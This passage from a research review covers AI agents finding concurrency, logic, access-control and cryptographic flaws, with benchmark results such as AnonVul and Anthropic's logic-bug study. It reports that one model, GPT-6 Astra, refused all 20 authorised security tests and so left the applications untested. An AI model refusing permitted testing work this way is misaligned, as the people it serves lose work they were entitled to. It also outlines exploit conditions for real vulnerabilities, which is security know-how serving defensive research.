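Most of the races involved memory that the program had already freed, and the agents found such errors harder even without a race. But that explains little of the gap, because among these errors alone, the stronger model triggered 6 of 22 races and 36 of 60 flaws that didn't involve a race.

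Reaching the faulty code was rarely the problem. In 29 of its failed attempts, on flaws of all kinds, the stronger model had set breakpoints, which pause a program at a chosen line, and the kernel hit at least one of them in all 29. Repeating the failed attempts raised the model's total from 56 to 64 of the 100 flaws within three rounds, and further repetition added nothing.

### Agents working against the clock

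Two very different tests against running systems also ended in failure, but both are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 web hacking exercises in May 2026. Their own system, with GPT-5, and Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.5, each solved 19 exercises, and both failed the race category. The researchers explain that their system could take only one step at a time. Claude Code could have started several helpers in parallel, but it did not recognize that the exercise required simultaneous actions.

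The explanation for GPT-5 seems incomplete, because those agents could write and run Python scripts, which can do several things at once. They may also not have realised that timing mattered. The race category contained just one exercise, which Claude Code attempted once, and one failed exercise can't establish a general weakness.

In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on real-time network interception, in which an attacker sits between two computers and reads or alters their messages as they pass. The attack requires an agent to react quickly, though it isn't a race condition in a program. GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and three specialised agent systems (AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal) all had a success rate of 0%. The researchers blame the agents' reliance on text descriptions of the network, their lack of direct control over it, and their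 difficulty doing things in parallel or responding in under a second.

Some attempts failed because the agents chose techniques that the network's settings already blocked, rather than because the agents were too slow. The models are also old (GPT-4 dates from 2023), so the 0% from September 2025 is not an estimate for current agents.

Newer results on races are much better. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model exploited "subtle race conditions" on Linux and other operating systems without human help. Two of the twelve Firefox bug reports that Mozilla published also describe races, both between the browser's restricted process and its more powerful parent process. For one of them, the AI system sent the browser thousands of certificate hashes (short codes that identify security certificates) to slow a copying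 operation and give the race more time to occur. In the bank example, this would be like slowing the balance check so much that another withdrawal nearly always arrived before it finished.

Mozilla used Mythos Preview and other models, and does not specify which found these two bugs. Both accounts are good evidence that agents can now trigger difficult races. Neither includes the number of races the agents missed, so we can't calculate a success rate to compare with the 29.2% for known Linux races.

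### Taking control of the schedule

In controlled scheduling, a tester chooses which thread runs next instead of waiting for unlucky timing. The tester adds a pause wherever a thread touches shared data or a lock, and at each pause a scheduler picks one thread to continue. The scheduler records its choices so a developer can replay a failing run exactly. Choosing well is hard because a single run of a large program may contain thousands of pauses, and only a few of them may matter.

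*REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) uses an AI agent to make the important scheduling choices. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, observes which threads use which data, reads the relevant code, suggests how a race might cause a failure, and lists a few events that must happen in a certain order. The scheduler tries to enforce that order and leaves everything else to chance.

One of the races it found was in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. SpiderMonkey keeps a list of compiled code blocks and a separate flag that records whether the list is empty. When one thread removed the last block, it computed that the list was empty but updated the flag a moment later. If another thread added a block in between, the late update marked the list as empty when it wasn't. The engine then skipped a safety check and could crash.

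The agent's first plan put the late update after the addition of the new block. The scheduler produced that order every time, but the program didn't crash because the other thread corrected the flag before anything read it. The agent then added two more events to the plan so that the thread would use the wrong flag before correcting it, and the program crashed. REINS found six new bugs in Mozilla's code, and developers have fixed the three in SpiderMonkey.

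Zhang and colleagues also compared REINS with other schedulers on 1,500 planted bugs. REINS found 769, the best conventional tool found 731, and a scheduler that chose threads at random found 439. Each tool ran only once, so REINS's lead of 38 bugs over the conventional tool may be partly luck. The agent's advantage was clearer on five versions of a video encoder, where REINS found 68 of 100 bugs and random scheduling found 30. Without information from real runs, the agent found only 41, because many of its plans relied on events that never happened.

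Even the best tool missed about half of the 1,500 bugs. Some misses were systematic, because every tool used a single starting input per program and some bugs needed different data. Other bugs might have been found with more time, since the three best tools were still finding bugs when the test ended at its five-hour limit. REINS also did worse than conventional tools when a variable had to build up to a specific value. The agent often identified what was needed, but the conventional tools reached the value by trying far more schedules.

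A scheduler can only reorder operations that a test runs, so someone must first write a test that runs the right operations together. *ConCovUp* (2026) compares two AI agents at writing such tests for nine software libraries. Claude Code's tests covered an average of 36.6% of the pairs of operations that access the same memory, and a specialised agent's tests covered 68.1%. The specialised agent's tests still missed nearly a third of the pairs, and no scheduler could find a race in those pairs using these tests.

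Agents can also help ordinary fuzzers concentrate on code where a race is likely. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that identify related functions in the Linux kernel and direct a fuzzer to exercise them more often. With such help, the researchers found a race in Linux's networking code that could free the same memory twice.

### SQLite's WAL-reset bug

SQLite is a small database that programmers build into other software, including web browsers. In one mode, it first writes changes to a separate file called the write-ahead log, or WAL. A checkpoint later copies them into the main database. Once a checkpoint has copied everything, SQLite can reset the log and write new changes from the start of the file.

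According to SQLite's developers, a race between a checkpoint and a new change could make the database lose data. The sequence is as follows, with invented page counts:

1. Checkpoint A copies all 10 pages of the log into the database.
2. Checkpoint B starts and notes that the log is 10 pages long.
3. Another connection saves a change, which resets the log and writes 8 new pages at the beginning.
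4. Checkpoint B doesn't notice the reset, and records that the first 10 pages are already in the database.
5. Further changes extend the new log to 15 pages.
6. Checkpoint C trusts the record and starts copying at page 11, so the 8 pages never reach the database.

As in the bank example, one operation acts on information that another has just made out of date. The damage goes unnoticed at first because SQLite has already confirmed that it saved the change.

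The SQLite bug was probably in every version from July 2010 to January 2026. It can occur only when at least two connections write or run checkpoints at the same instant, and SQLite's developers have never reproduced it without adding code to force the timing. They estimate that it happens no more often than failures caused by faulty storage drives or cosmic rays.

Tailscale's *How we tracked down a 16-year-old SQLite bug* (2026) describes 19 cases of database corruption over six months, beginning in August 2025. The bug was discovered because Tailscale, which provides private computer networks, used SQLite in an unusual way. It controlled its own checkpoints and ran them very frequently, so the race had far more chances to occur than it does for most users. Its engineers still couldn't reproduce the corruption in a test or connect it to a particular customer, time of day or level of load.

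Tailscale had begun logging every change to its databases so that it could recover faster from a failure by replaying them. Two replays showed that saved data had disappeared. SQLite's developers then built a tool that recorded what happened during checkpoints, and Tailscale installed it on its live service. The records from the next corruption led the developers to the bug, which they fixed on 3 March 2026.

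After installing the fix, Tailscale added a warning for when a change and a reset collided. The warning took two months to appear, which was surprisingly long given that there had been about three corruptions a month on average, although they had always been irregular and had once stopped for six weeks. The warning confirmed that the dangerous timing did occur on Tailscale's service, but the four further months without corruption are better evidence that the fix worked.

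*Breaking the WAL* (Sverre, 2026) describes how the bug was later reproduced in 15 minutes on the platform of Antithesis, a company that sells software for testing under controlled, repeatable conditions. Claude wrote a simple test that ran writes and checkpoints at the same time and checked general rules, such as that no saved change may be lost. The same test found nothing in the fixed version. This clean result means more than most because the test had just caught the bug in the old version.

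However, Sverre works for Antithesis and set out to find a known bug, as matklad did with the Rust library. The test was generic, but someone who did not know about the bug might not have aimed it at checkpoints, so the 15 minutes are weak evidence of how long it would have taken to discover the bug.

The same caution applies to *Hunting a 16-year-old SQLite bug with TLA+*, by Manino and Carretero, two engineers at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. They built a simplified mathematical model of the log and its checkpoints, then used a program called a model checker to explore the orders in which the steps could happen. The checker found a 20-state sequence that lost a page, and found no such sequence once they added SQLite's fix. The engineers already knew about the bug when they chose which parts of SQLite to model.

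Both tests also needed an explicit rule that saved data must not disappear. REINS detects only crashes, hangs and failed assertions, so it could force SQLite's threads into the order that loses data and still report nothing, unless a programmer had added a check for the missing data.

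## Wrong behaviour that causes no crash

SQLite's lost pages came from a logic error. The program violated its own invariant that saved data stays saved, but otherwise ran normally. This error occurred only with rare timing, but many logic errors occur every time the faulty code runs, and a tester that watches only for crashes misses those too.

Maaz and colleagues' agent found one in a Python toolkit for Amazon's cloud service. A function in the toolkit cuts a dictionary, which is a table of names and values, into smaller pieces. Because of a missing step, the function never moved past its starting point and kept returning the first piece. With an invented price list and two items per piece, the result looks like this:

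| Piece | What the function should return | What it returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple 1, pear 2 | apple 1, pear 2 |
| 2 | plum 3, fig 4 | apple 1, pear 2 |

Both pieces are valid dictionaries of the right size, and the program uses only memory it is allowed to use. A fuzzer could run this function a billion times, with full coverage, and report nothing. The only sign of the bug is that the plum and the fig are missing, and a tester can't detect that unless it has the rule that the pieces should combine to form the original.

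Languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors automatically. In *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, Drescher (2026) writes that security researchers are paying more attention to logic errors because these languages have become more widespread.

### Twenty-one old bugs and four methods

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, compares four ways of using an AI model to find such errors. The researchers collected 21 logic errors that became public between 2016 and 2026 and that developers had since fixed. Nine came from SQLite, eight from image-png (a library for PNG images), three from the compression library zstd and one from Brotli, another compression library. Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before each fix and searched it in four ways:

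- **Agentic code review:** the model reads the code and looks for flaws.
- **Informal correctness proof:** the model tries to argue, step by step, that the code obeys its rules. A step that fails may point to a bug. Unlike the proofs that Anthropic produced for 123 libraries, these don't go through a proof-checking program.
- **AI-assisted fuzzing:** the model writes checks, and a fuzzer applies them to large numbers of generated inputs.
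- **Symbolic execution:** an engine runs the program with symbols in place of actual values and works out which inputs would lead to each outcome.

The model had to demonstrate a bug, not just describe it. Pogorelec explains that it could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and that the researchers compared how the old and fixed versions handled them after the run. The bug counted as found if any input gave a different output or return value. Each method had three runs at each bug and needed to find it in only one.

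In the blind trials, the model had to work out from the code what the program was supposed to do. In the informed trials, the researchers also supplied the invariant that the bug broke.

| Method | Bugs found without the invariant | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
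| AI-assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution is misleading, because the model found them by reading the source code during the trial. The engine confirmed only two of them.

Code review found nine more bugs with the invariant than without it, and the proofs found 13 more. The model and the code were the same in both trials, so Mythos 5 could follow the relevant code and build an input that triggered the fault. In the blind trials, it often lacked the information that a particular behaviour was wrong.

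The proofs probably gained more because the model has to choose a rule before it can prove anything. If it picks a rule that the code obeys, the proof succeeds and the bug stays hidden. In a code review, the model can start from a line that looks odd and work out afterwards which rule it breaks.

Fuzzing hardly benefited from the invariant. A check can detect a fault only when some input triggers it, and these faults were evidently hard to trigger with generated inputs. The missing oracle is therefore only part of the reason fuzzers miss logic errors, and a fuzzer with a perfect oracle might still miss most of these 21 faults.

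The informed trials also gave the model more help than a specification normally would. A full specification of SQLite would contain a great many rules, nearly all of which the program obeys. The researchers picked out the one it broke, which also revealed roughly where to look. The scores of 20 and 21 are therefore better read as an upper limit on what developers would gain by writing their rules down.

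### Newer models and remembered bugs

The researchers repeated the blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, found 15. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian news article, *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, that Claude Opus 5.5 found 13.

A code review in which an AI agent finds no errors can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the code. A developer who relied on Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025 would have had almost no evidence about errors of this kind, and repeating the review with the same model would probably have added little.

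Some of the improvement may come from memory. Antipov reports that the newer models could recall some of the bugs without seeing any code. This weakens the comparison between old and new models, since a newer model's training data is more likely to include descriptions of each bug.

Whether the model remembered the bugs matters less when comparing blind and informed trials, because both used the same model. Mythos 5 missed ten bugs in the blind code review but found nearly all of them once it had the invariant, which it would not have needed if it had simply remembered them.

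### What 21 bugs can establish

If the 21 bugs were a random sample of all logic errors, finding 11 of them would be compatible with a true success rate of about 32% to 72%.

The sample is also far from random. SQLite and image-png supplied 17 of the 21 bugs, so a quirk in either project could shift the totals substantially. All four projects take in data and return data, so the researchers could score a bug by comparing outputs. An error that only assigns a file to the wrong owner would need a different test. None of the four projects manages user permissions, so the experiment is poor evidence about permission flaws.

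Some of the differences between methods are still too large to attribute to luck. Code review beat fuzzing by 11 to 0 in the blind trials, and two equally good methods would produce a split that lopsided about once in a thousand tries. Code review's 11 to 8 lead over informal proofs is much weaker evidence of a real difference. Even if code review found all eight of the bugs that the proofs found, its lead rests on three bugs, and with equally good methods, all three would go to the same method a quarter of the time.

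The scoring could also reward guesswork. The researchers assumed that a model that submitted a successful input had understood the broken rule, but a run allowed 1,000 inputs. If one ordinary input in 1,000 happens to trigger a bug, the chance that 1,000 random inputs include at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%, and over three runs it rises to 95%. The poor results from fuzzing suggest that few of these bugs were so easy to trigger. They don't rule it out, because a fuzzer may trigger a bug without any of its checks detecting it. The scoring also had no penalty for wrong guesses, so it can't show how many false alarms a developer would have to read.

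Only the target bugs counted, as in Yang and colleagues' test. Across all the methods, the models found 316 other bugs in the old versions of the four projects. Developers already knew of or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

### New flaws in macOS, Caliptra, Linux and Rust

Anthropic's researchers also searched other software for unknown flaws, and code review found one in macOS, in a helper program that the Mac's file manager runs with full administrative rights. According to Antipov, any local user could have used the flaw to change who owned system files and so take control of the computer. Apple's newer hardware protections for memory would not have stopped the attack, because it does not corrupt memory. Apple has fixed the flaw, which it attributes to a race condition.

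Code review also found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks firmware before the chip runs it. An attacker could replace the firmware after Caliptra had checked it and before the chip loaded it. As in the bank example, the program acts on a check that is already out of date. Caliptra's developers have fixed this flaw too.

The informal proofs did best on two programs that check other programs. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel through a system called eBPF, and a component called the verifier first checks whether each program is safe. The Rust compiler does something similar when it rejects code that could misuse memory. A logic error in such a checker makes it approve a program it should have rejected. Any crash happens later, in that program, so a fuzzer that waits for the verifier itself to crash can't detect the error.

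The proofs exposed more than 100 errors in the eBPF verifier. One had been there since 2020 and could have given a local user greater privileges. The verifier applied a sound rule, that a certain kind of pointer (a memory address) is never zero, to a comparison that checked only 32 bits. Those bits can be zero even when the full address is not, so the verifier drew a false conclusion and allowed a dangerous read. Kernel developers have received all the reports and have been releasing fixes.

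Claude found several dozen ways that code the Rust compiler accepts as safe can break Rust's guarantees. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it. Rust's developers traced the error to a version of the compiler from April 2019. They already knew of around 178 open problems of this general type. Anthropic calls Claude's findings bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the usual sense, because a programmer would have to write the odd code before anyone could exploit it.

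Both checkers must never approve unsafe code, which is an unusually clear invariant. The model did not have to guess it, which may be why the proofs worked so well here. In the benchmark, the proofs found every bug when the model had the invariant. The long list of errors in the eBPF verifier is therefore weak evidence about ordinary applications, where the rules are often much less clear.

### Comparing two programs

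A fuzzer can find logic errors if it has an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a program behaved correctly. One way to provide this without specifying the right answer is to run each input through two programs that should agree and report any difference. For example, compiler testers can generate a random program, compile it with and without optimisations (changes meant to make it faster), and check that both versions do the same thing.

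Anthropic scored its benchmark by this method, using the fixed version of each program as the reference. Someone looking for an unknown bug has no fixed version, so they need a separate implementation, or at least an older release, to compare against. Most programs have no separate implementation, and writing one just for testing may take as much work as writing the original.

Two implementations can also share a mistake. If both teams misread the same sentence in a standard, their outputs agree and the fuzzer reports nothing. An older release of the same program is even more likely to share the bug, so comparing releases mainly catches errors that a recent change introduced.

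Two programs can also disagree when both are right. Databases may return the same rows in different orders if the query doesn't specify one. To avoid thousands of false alarms, a tester can sort all the results before comparing them, but then the tester will never notice if one of the databases ignores a request to sort. Many such adjustments hide some real bugs along with the false alarms, and the person who makes them may not realise which bugs they hide.

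### Checking a stated rule

The other way is to state a rule and check it on every input, which requires only one program. Maaz and colleagues' agent caught the dictionary bug by putting the pieces back together and checking that the result matched the original. The same idea works for compression, where decompressing a compressed file should give back the original.

Other rules concern the form of the output or the relation between outputs. The agent compared a function's colour descriptions with the standard format and found that the function left out a closing bracket. It also checked that different inputs give different hashes and found a function that gave every list the same hash.

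It is easy to write a rule that is too weak. A sorting function that always returned an empty list would pass a test that checks only the order of the items, because an empty list has no items out of order. The test also has to check that the result contains the same items as the input.

A rule can also be too strict. There are more possible inputs than hashes, so some inputs must share a hash, and even a good hash function will occasionally break the agent's rule against this. That hardly mattered for a function that gave every list the same hash, but over billions of inputs the rule could produce false alarms.

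Many rules are hard to check from the output alone. Drescher therefore recommends modifying the target slightly so that it checks its own invariants as it runs, much as a sanitizer does for memory. The talk applies this to site isolation, a browser security feature that runs each website in its own restricted process. The browser's central process tracks which process belongs to which site. If it makes a mistake, one site may be able to read another's cookies, which can include the data that keeps a user logged in, and the page may still look normal.

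Drescher's team added two such checks, a "leak sanitizer" and a "process sanitizer", and wrote a fuzzer that concentrates on unusual ways of moving and communicating between sites. It found four site-isolation bugs in Chrome and Firefox. An ordinary fuzzer might have triggered the same bugs without reporting them. Drescher expects the approach to work for other complex applications, but one case study with four bugs is weak evidence for that. The approach also needs someone who knows which browser process may hold which data and can update the checks as the browser changes.

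A language model can reduce the work of writing rules. Maaz and colleagues' agent already writes its own rules, and *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* proposes having a model write down its assumptions about a program so that a fuzzer can test them. This would combine the model's ability to guess what code is for with the fuzzer's ability to try huge numbers of inputs. But when a test fails, the assumption may be wrong rather than the program, so someone has to check which it is.

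Confirming that behaviour is wrong can take far longer than confirming a crash. Maaz and colleagues had three experts review their highest-priority bugs, at an average of one hour per bug, and dropped any bug that even one expert was unsure about. At that pace, reviewing the 984 reports from the agent's first round would have taken nearly 1,000 hours, and some cases would still have been unresolved. After dateutil's maintainers rejected the report about Easter, the researchers concluded that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide the right rule.

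## Flaws in access rights, business rules and design

The maintainers of dateutil could say whether a weekday Easter was a bug because they knew what their function was for. An application with user accounts, orders or private files has many more rules that depend on its purpose. Some concern access rights, meaning who may read or change what, and others concern the business, such as when a customer can get a refund. A business-logic flaw lets a legitimate operation break a rule specific to the application. The program doesn't crash, and a request that breaks the rule can look the same as one that obeys it.

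Suppose an online shop wants to give each customer a single $10 discount, and its designers decide that every account gets one coupon. If a programmer's slip makes the coupon work twice, the rule is right but the code is wrong. The designers might also leave out a rule, for example that nobody may order a negative quantity. A customer who puts one $50 lamp and minus two $25 cushions in the basket then owes

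50 − 2 × 25 = $0

The rule itself may be mistaken. For example, the program may give each account one coupon, as designed, while one person opens ten accounts and collects ten discounts.

Strictly speaking, only an omitted or mistaken rule is a design flaw, because a program that followed the design perfectly would still contain it. A careful tester may notice a coding error because it often conflicts with the documentation or the rest of the program. But if the code and the documentation contain the same mistaken rule, there is no such conflict to notice.

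A flaw in Graylog, an application for managing logs, is hard to classify. Users can create access tokens, which let a program act with the powers of the token's owner. The faulty version checked whether a user was allowed to create tokens, but not whether the new token would belong to that user. An ordinary user could therefore obtain a token with an administrator's powers.

The Graylog flaw is a coding error if the designers had decided that users could create tokens only for themselves, and a design flaw if they had decided which users could create tokens but not for whom. Yang and colleagues describe "only for their own account" as Graylog's policy, which suggests a coding error. But they reconstructed the policy from the code, the security advisory and the fix, and the last two were written after someone had noticed the problem.

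### The AnonVul benchmark

The Graylog flaw is one of 132 in AnonVul, the benchmark Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. They come from public advisories issued between January 2025 and March 2026 and affect software in nine programming-language families. AnonVul is better evidence about permissions and business rules than Anthropic's 21 logic errors, which came from databases and file-format libraries.

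For each flaw, the researchers set up a running copy of the application with invented users and data. They gave the agent a login with limited rights and asked it to look for logic flaws. Each agent system had one attempt with the source code and one without, with a limit of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt.

The oracle had to detect the broken rule itself, because the application's responses looked normal. In the Graylog test, a hidden recorder counted a success only when one user obtained a working token that belonged to another. The researchers checked that each oracle reported no success on the fixed version of the software. They also reviewed every attempt and found none that the oracles had scored wrongly.

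To hide the software's identity, they renamed Graylog "operations-console" and disguised 14 other details that might have given it away.

| Agent's model | Success without source code | Success with source code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
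| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |
| All six | 11.11% | 18.06% | 14.58% |

Together, the six systems found 63 of the 132 flaws. Each flaw had 12 attempts (six systems, with and without source code). If all the flaws had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of at least one success on a given flaw would have been

1 − (1 − 0.1458)¹² ≈ 0.85

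and the systems would have found about 112 flaws between them. Instead, they kept finding the same ones. For many of the other 69 flaws, repeating the same tests would probably add little.

Source code helped every system, though less than one might expect. The systems found 22 flaws only when they had the code and five only when they didn't. Code shows what a program does with a request, but often not whether the user should have been allowed to make it.

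The agents' success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher on access-control flaws than on the rest, and 11.9 points lower on flaws in workflows and callbacks (where one system notifies another of an event). No attempt succeeded on the flaws that depended on interpreting context. An agent can probably guess that one user should not see another's private data in almost any application, but it is much less likely to guess the conditions for a refund.

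In 976 of the 1,353 failed attempts (72.1%), the agent never submitted a demonstration of any flaw. All of these applications had a known vulnerability, so the lack of a submission did not mean that an application was safe.

### Five causes of failure

Yang and colleagues assigned each failed attempt to one main cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to infer the rule | 34.59% | On Gitea, which hosts source code, GPT-5.4 never worked out that a collaborator with read-only access should not see an unpublished release |
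| Losing control of the test | 24.24% | On Spree, a shop system, GLM 5.2 kept asking for order numbers it had made up, and never had a real order to test with |
| Searching in the wrong direction | 22.25% | On Moodle, a teaching platform, GPT-5.4 pursued exposed installation files and never tested whether staff could read another group's data |
| Misjudging a result | 14.41% | On UnoPim, a product catalogue, MiniMax M2.5 took a response as proof of success although the page itself said "401 Unauthorized" |
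| Not using evidence | 4.51% | On n8n, which automates tasks, Kimi K2.6 saw in the code that a stop command lacked an ownership check, but never tested it |

A single ordinary request triggers the Gitea flaw, so an agent that knew the rule would have needed little more work to find it. Eight of the 12 attempts still missed it. Claude Opus 4.8 found it even without the source code, by working out what a read-only collaborator should not be able to obtain.

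These causes are hard to separate. GPT-5.4's failure on Gitea, where it found four other defects, could equally count as searching in the wrong direction. Similarly, an agent that spends its time on installation files hasn't inferred the relevant rule. The two causes together account for about 57% of the failures, and that total is probably more reliable than the figure for either one.

The causes of failure also varied by model. Losing control of the test caused 55.8% of Kimi K2.6's failures but only 9.4% of Opus 4.8's. Failing to infer the rule caused 59.1% of Opus 4.8's failures. Better agents may therefore stop making up order numbers and still not know which rule to test. GPT-5.4 doesn't quite fit this pattern, since half of its failures came from searching in the wrong direction.

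More time did little to help. The rerun with larger budgets produced only 8 successes in 160 scheduled attempts. In that rerun, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, spent an hour and $27.62 on Grav, a system for managing websites. It tested ideas about password resets and two-factor authentication, but none of them led to the flaw.

A newer model seems to have mattered more than the larger budget. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 4 of the 19 attempts that its provider's safeguards allowed, while the original six systems succeeded in 4 of 120. These counts are small, and GPT-5.6 Sol's four successes came from at most three applications.

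The other new model, GPT-6 Astra, refused all 20 attempts. A refusal is not evidence of what the model could have found, but it leaves the application untested. Counting refusals together with completed tests that found nothing overstates how much testing took place.

### What the software's name gives away

To measure the effect of hiding names, the researchers restored the product names and version numbers for 20 of the flaws. Successes rose from 51 of 240 attempts (21.25%) to 98 (40.83%). They had picked the 20 flaws to balance earlier successes and failures, so 40.83% is not an estimate of the success rate for all 132.

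A software product's name can help an agent recall how the software works, including its functions and user roles, or recall a published flaw. In 24.2% of the attempts with names restored, the agent used knowledge about vulnerabilities, such as old advisories. On Copyparty, a file server, successes rose from 2 of 12 attempts to 12 of 12 with the name restored. In one of those attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled the product's search function before it found the flaw.

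Knowing the software's name also seems to have helped agents work out some of the missing rules. An agent that recognises Gitea, for example, may already know what a read-only collaborator is. Failing to infer the rule caused 4.9% of the failures when agents knew the name, compared with 34.59% in the main test. The comparison is rough because the main test covered all 132 flaws.

Memory sometimes misled the agents. When the names were restored, 64 attempts changed from failure to success, but 17 changed from success to failure. Some of these changes may be luck, since an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. But in one attempt on Gitea, Kimi K2.6 recalled several of the product's old vulnerabilities and spent the whole run pursuing them instead of the real flaw.

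The success rate with hidden names is more relevant to a company testing an internal application that no model has read about. When testing a famous open-source product, an agent would also benefit in practice from general knowledge of how the product works. Remembering an old advisory does little to reveal a new flaw, though, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from general knowledge and how much from remembered advisories.

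### Missing checks and convincing ones

The access-control flaws in AnonVul were easier than the rest, but an agent without direction can still miss most flaws of this type. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 web applications. An agent running on MiniMax M2.5, the model that came last in AnonVul, found 3 of the 30 when asked to audit each application's source code.

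The agent used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed turns, and it ended 24 of the 30 runs by declaring itself finished. The applications had a median of 220 routes (the addresses where a web application accepts requests). The agent read whatever drew its attention and kept no record of what it skipped.

ABSENTIA, the researchers' own system, lists the routes, then sends an agent to each one. The agent infers what rules the route should obey, finds the code that should enforce them, and tries to describe a request that would break them. With the same model, ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws. For two of those, it also reported the flaw in the fixed version, so a stricter count is 17. Two conventional analysis programs, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none.

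A large share of the unguided agent's misses evidently came from how it searched rather than from what the model could understand. Even so, MiniMax M2.5 would not necessarily find most of AnonVul's flaws with better direction. ABSENTIA only had to describe a flaw in source code, whereas AnonVul's agents had to demonstrate one in a running application, and AnonVul includes many flaws unrelated to access. ABSENTIA also produced many doubtful reports, and a second AI model confirmed only 51% of them.

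ABSENTIA's remaining misses look harder to eliminate. Of the 11 flaws, three were on routes that it never listed and eight were on routes that an agent had read and misjudged. In a separate test, the researchers ran the system five times on each of eight smaller applications. It found the flaw every time in four of them and never in two, so repetition could have changed the result in only the other two.

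An agent can misjudge a route because the code contains a check, but the wrong one. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a business-intelligence platform that checks whether a user may delete an access token before deleting it. The check looks normal but always passes, because the program describes the token using the requester's identity, which makes the token appear to belong to the requester. An AI model that read this code reported no flaw, and when the researchers asked whether the program restricted deletion, the model cited this useless check.

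The FLINT system accepts the model's findings that data needs protection. When the model finds that a check already protects the data, a separate program verifies this by tracing where each value in the check comes from. FLINT caught 85.2% of the vulnerable versions in a set of 69 known flaws, compared with 46.7% for the same model reading the same code. It also found 112 new exploitable flaws in open-source applications.

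FLINT can still miss a flaw if the model never lists the data that needs protecting, because the second program then has nothing to verify. It also assumes that each user needs permission for each object, and leaves out links that are meant to be shared. It doesn't address the design question of whether an application should offer such links.

### Testing the claim that AI cannot find these flaws

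ITPro reports a survey in which professional software testers named poor understanding of business logic as AI's biggest limitation. One said the tools struggle with rules such as limiting a coupon to one use per customer. Kaplan (2026), in *Agentic AI Pen Testing*, lists business logic and authorisation among the blind spots of AI agents and recommends that human researchers take over in these areas.

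Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* covers surveys of around 450 security professionals by Cobalt, a security-testing company. In 2026, 78% said fully automated scanners had missed critical vulnerabilities. The share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing had fallen from 29% to 9% in a year.

These are opinions, and a survey can't show how many flaws a tool missed. Respondents may also have had different tools in mind. Kaplan runs Synack, which sells security testing, and companies that sell human expertise benefit if customers distrust full automation. The surveys are good evidence that practitioners have lost confidence, but they reveal little about what the best current agents can do.

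The hacking exercises from May 2026 support the sceptics more directly. Bouchari and colleagues included three exercises on business logic among their 30, and both systems they compared consistently missed flaws in how an application was supposed to work, looking for standard technical faults instead. Across all 30 exercises, the planning part of the researchers' own system identified the flaw in 23, and the system solved 19 of those. It therefore failed more often at recognising the flaw (seven exercises) than at exploiting one it had recognised (four). Still, three exercises on business logic are very few, and the models tested are no longer among the strongest.

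AI can find some of these flaws. AnonVul alone contains 63 that AI found with the software's name hidden, and FLINT's 112 flaws were new, so no model could have remembered them from a published advisory. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found several ways for strangers to make themselves administrators of web applications, and ways to log in without a password or a second authentication factor. They don't report how many such flaws the model missed, and the rule that a login page should keep strangers out is very easy to guess.

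AnonVul's low scores may also be out of date. It includes no results for Anthropic's Mythos models or for GPT-6 Astra, which refused to take part. On Anthropic's 21 logic errors, the blind score rose from one to 15 in little more than a year of new models. Scores on business rules may not improve at the same rate, but the 23.11% score measures Claude Opus 4.8 under tight limits and is a poor guide to what AI can do in general.

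### Weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography

More surprising evidence came in a joint statement with OpenAI that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December 2026. Each company had been testing models it had not yet released, and each independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. They pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

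These are design flaws in the strict sense, because even a flawless program is weak if the mathematics it implements is weak. Similarly, a shop that correctly limits each account to one coupon still gives ten discounts to a person with ten accounts. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that Mythos Preview found weaknesses in popular cryptography libraries, but those came from programmers' mistakes in implementing sound methods, so correcting the code would fix them.

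The discovery shows that a search with AI models can expose mistaken assumptions in designs that experts have examined closely. It is much weaker evidence about an AI agent working alone. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders don't know how much the researchers guided the models, how many attempts they made or which other weaknesses they missed.

Cryptography also has the advantage of a precise security goal, which most business software lacks. Someone without the key should be unable to read a message or forge a signature, and a tester can check a forged signature by running the ordinary verification program. A shop's refund policy, by contrast, may be unwritten and known only to a few employees.

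### How much a stated goal helps

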